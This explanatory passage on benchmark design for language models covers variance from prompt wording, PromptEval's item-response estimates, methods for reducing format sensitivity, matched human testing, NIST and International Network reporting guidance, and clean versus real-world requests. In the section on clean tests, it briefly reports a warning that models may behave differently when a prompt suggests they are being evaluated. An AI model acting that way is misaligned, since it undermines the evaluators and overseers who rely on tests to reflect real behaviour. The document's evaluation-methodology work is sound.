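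√(w² / k + s² / n)

where w is the standard deviation between wordings and s is the standard deviation of a single answer. For a model that gets 70% right, s is about 46 points.

| Design | Answers needed | Error from wording | Error from items | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,600 items | 1,600 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 wording, 16,000 items | 16,000 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 wordings, 400 items each | 1,600 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
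| 16 wordings, 100 items each | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Using ten times as many items reduces the total error by only 0.2 points. Using sixteen wordings instead of one reduces the error from wording to 1 point without raising the cost of running the test, because the model still gives 1,600 answers. The cheapest design draws a wording at random for each item, but it can't show which wording is best or worst.

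However, adding wordings is no substitute for adding items. If the model answers the same 100 items in all 16 wordings, the error from the choice of items could still be as high as 4.6 points.

Comparing two models on the same prompt cancels the effect of its wording only if the wording changes both scores equally. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that the formats that suit one model only weakly predict those that suit another, and recommends reporting a range of scores over plausible formats. If the effects on the two models are unrelated and each model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points with one wording and 1.4 when averaged over sixteen.

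The designer can estimate the variation between wordings from a small trial, but has to subtract the effect of chance. If each wording has its own 100 items, scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points even if all the wordings are equally good. An observed standard deviation of 6.1 points would therefore mean a true standard deviation of about 4 points (√(6.1² − 4.6²)).

### Estimating a hundred prompts from a few runs

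Percentiles require scores for many prompts. Testing 100 prompts on 1,000 items each would take 100,000 answers. Using only 20 items per prompt would reduce that to 2,000, but each score would have a standard error of about 10 points. The best and worst prompts would then seem to differ by roughly 50 points even if all 100 were equally good.

PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed, gets more out of those 2,000 answers. It first spreads them evenly, so that every prompt and every item gets about the same number of trials. It then fits a model from item response theory, with prompts in the place of test-takers:

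probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

Here θ_i is how well prompt i works and β_j is how difficult item j is. The model adjusts a prompt's estimate if its 20 items happened to be hard. PromptEval uses the fitted values to predict the 980 missing answers for each prompt, averages them with the 20 real ones, and sorts the resulting 100 scores to find the percentiles. A more elaborate version also uses features of the prompts, such as the number of line breaks, so that results for one prompt help predict results for similar prompts.

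On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the percentiles of scores across 100 prompts, using about as many model answers as it takes to test two prompts in full. The median needed few answers, and the extreme percentiles needed more. The basic equation assumes that a good prompt raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, so the estimates can be wrong when a prompt helps with some questions and hurts with others. The percentiles describe only the chosen prompts, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them.

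They also ran all 100 prompts on 15 open models. For most models, scores with the best and worst prompts differed by around 10 points within a single MMLU subject, but by much less when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects. A test of one narrow subject therefore needs more prompt wordings than a test of many subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt.

The prompt for a model that marks answers needs the same treatment. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated how 100 marking prompts affected the scores of four models of similar ability, and 36% of the prompts changed the models' ranking.

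### Making the model less sensitive

Another approach is to reduce the model's sensitivity instead of averaging over it. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to do this on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each method, they measured the spread in scores over ten formats and compared it with the spread for ordinary prompts containing two solved examples.

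| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for any option the model favours across a whole batch of questions | 6 of 8 | Higher for all eight |
| Template ensemble | Averages the model's probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples in varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

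Batch calibration did best, but it assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. When the researchers made the same option correct for 90% of the questions, its performance fell more than that of any other method. Fine-tuning raised accuracy because the models learned from the correct answers to similar questions. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompts.

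The larger models' scores varied less between prompt formats. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Asking each question in several formats and taking the most common answer reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

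The variation between formats also depended on how Seleznyov and colleagues read the answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation between formats was about 16 points when the model wrote its answer and 1.5 points when they took the option with the highest probability. They accepted a written answer only if it matched the key exactly, so some of the 16 points may come from rigid marking, the problem that Hua and colleagues identified.

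These methods change what the score measures. A model that scores 80% with batch calibration may not score 80% for someone typing a single question, because calibration needs a batch of questions and access to the model's probabilities. A tester should use such a method only if the model's users will use it too, or should also report the score without it.

### Giving people the same test

When comparing models with people, the default is to give both the same items, variants, instructions, examples, answer format and tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, sets out these conditions and proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It places each system within the range of human scores by calculating the share of people the system outperforms. Measuring whether prompt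 changes affect models and people differently also requires human scores on each variant.

Someone who has just solved the plain version of the baker's problem already knows the answer to the reworded one, so each person should see only one version of each item. Half of each person's items should use the original wording and half the new wording, with the halves swapped for other people. A model can answer every version, as long as each goes into a new conversation.

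The human test needs more participants than many experiments recruit. If people answer about 80% of questions correctly, measuring their change in score to within 3 percentage points either way takes about 1,400 answers to each version. For two versions, that is 2,800 answers, or 140 people answering 20 questions each.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask testers to describe the human sample, how they recruited it, how they got people to perform well and how the human test differed from the model's. Testers should include time limits and pay in that description, because short time limits and fixed fees can both lower human scores. The nearest equivalents for a model are its reasoning setting and its token limit, so testers should report those too.

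A test can be unfair even when people and models take it under identical conditions. On the simple grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used, people easily beat o3 when both saw pictures, but the scores were close when o3 read the grids as digits.

Whether to use pictures or text depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of seeing should give pictures to both models and people. In a test of finding abstract rules, pictures add an irrelevant difficulty for a model that sees poorly, just as a page of digits would for a person. Burnell and colleagues similarly treat text as a separate sense that models have and people lack, and say that a system should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye. The safest course is to test both groups in both formats and publish all four scores.

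Tools cause a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, but point out that a history test no longer measures what a model remembers if the model can search the internet. They say human test-takers should at least have the same tools. Even then, the conditions may not be equal, since a code interpreter is little use to someone who can't program. Under Ivanova's rule, which covers all these cases, testers should justify any difference in conditions and state it prominently.

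### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and invited comments until the end of March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft has three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

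The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. It asks testers to record:

- the prompt template, the model version, the company hosting the model, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- every change they made to the prompt while preparing the test, why they made it and how it affected the results
- the settings they tried and rejected
- how they divided the items between tuning and final testing
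- the full text of the inputs and outputs.

According to the guide, testers should always mark every model in the same way, but they may use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out what each can do. They should also run several trials of each item. Repeating one prompt doesn't average out the effect of an unlucky wording, however, so a tester who wants to control for wording has to vary the prompt as well.

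A separate NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describes a form of regression that estimates how difficult each item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. NIST demonstrates the method with 22 models on three benchmarks. A tester who includes the wording as one of the sources can use the result to see whether the next test needs more wordings or more items.

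Readers need these details because companies sometimes change a benchmark before using it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into an open-ended one for its report on o3. OpenAI explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, but it also means that readers can't compare the score directly with results on the original.

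### Clean tests and real requests

The main objection to these controls is that real requests are long, vague and crowded with instructions. A user might paste in a chain of 30 emails, ask the model to "sort this out" and add five conditions, two of which conflict. A model that does well on short, clear questions may fail on such requests, so a clean test can overstate how useful the model is. A clean test may also be recognizable as a test, and the International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests they are being evaluated.

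This is a good reason not to rely on a clean score alone, but failures on a test made only of messy requests are hard to explain. The cause could be a lack of ability, the length of the emails or a misunderstanding of "sort this out". Burnell and colleagues regard the two kinds of test as complementary. Tests of separate abilities help to explain failures, and tests on real work help people decide whether to use a system.

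A tester can collect real requests, ask the people who wrote them what they meant, and write a clear, short version of each with the same correct answer. The tester can then report the scores on the original and rewritten requests side by side. The results in the table are invented.

| | Clean version | Real request | Change | Differential against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 68% | −24 | −16 |
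| Model B | 86% | 79% | −7 | +1 |
| People | 88% | 80% | −8 | |

Model A is better at the task itself, but a company whose customers write like this should choose model B. The company would have picked model A if it had seen only the clean scores. Model A's developers, seeing only its scores on the real requests, might have tried to teach it a skill it already had.

The realistic score applies only to requests like those in the sample. Lawyers write different prompts from teenagers, so a company should collect requests from its own users if it can. The test should also let models and people ask what the user meant, if the finished product will allow such questions.

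The two scores don't show which feature of the real requests lowered model A's score by 24 points. To find out, its developers can start from the clean version and restore one feature at a time, first the 30 emails, then the vague wording, then the five conditions. If the emails alone bring the score down to 70%, clearer instructions won't help much, but a program that picks out the relevant emails might.
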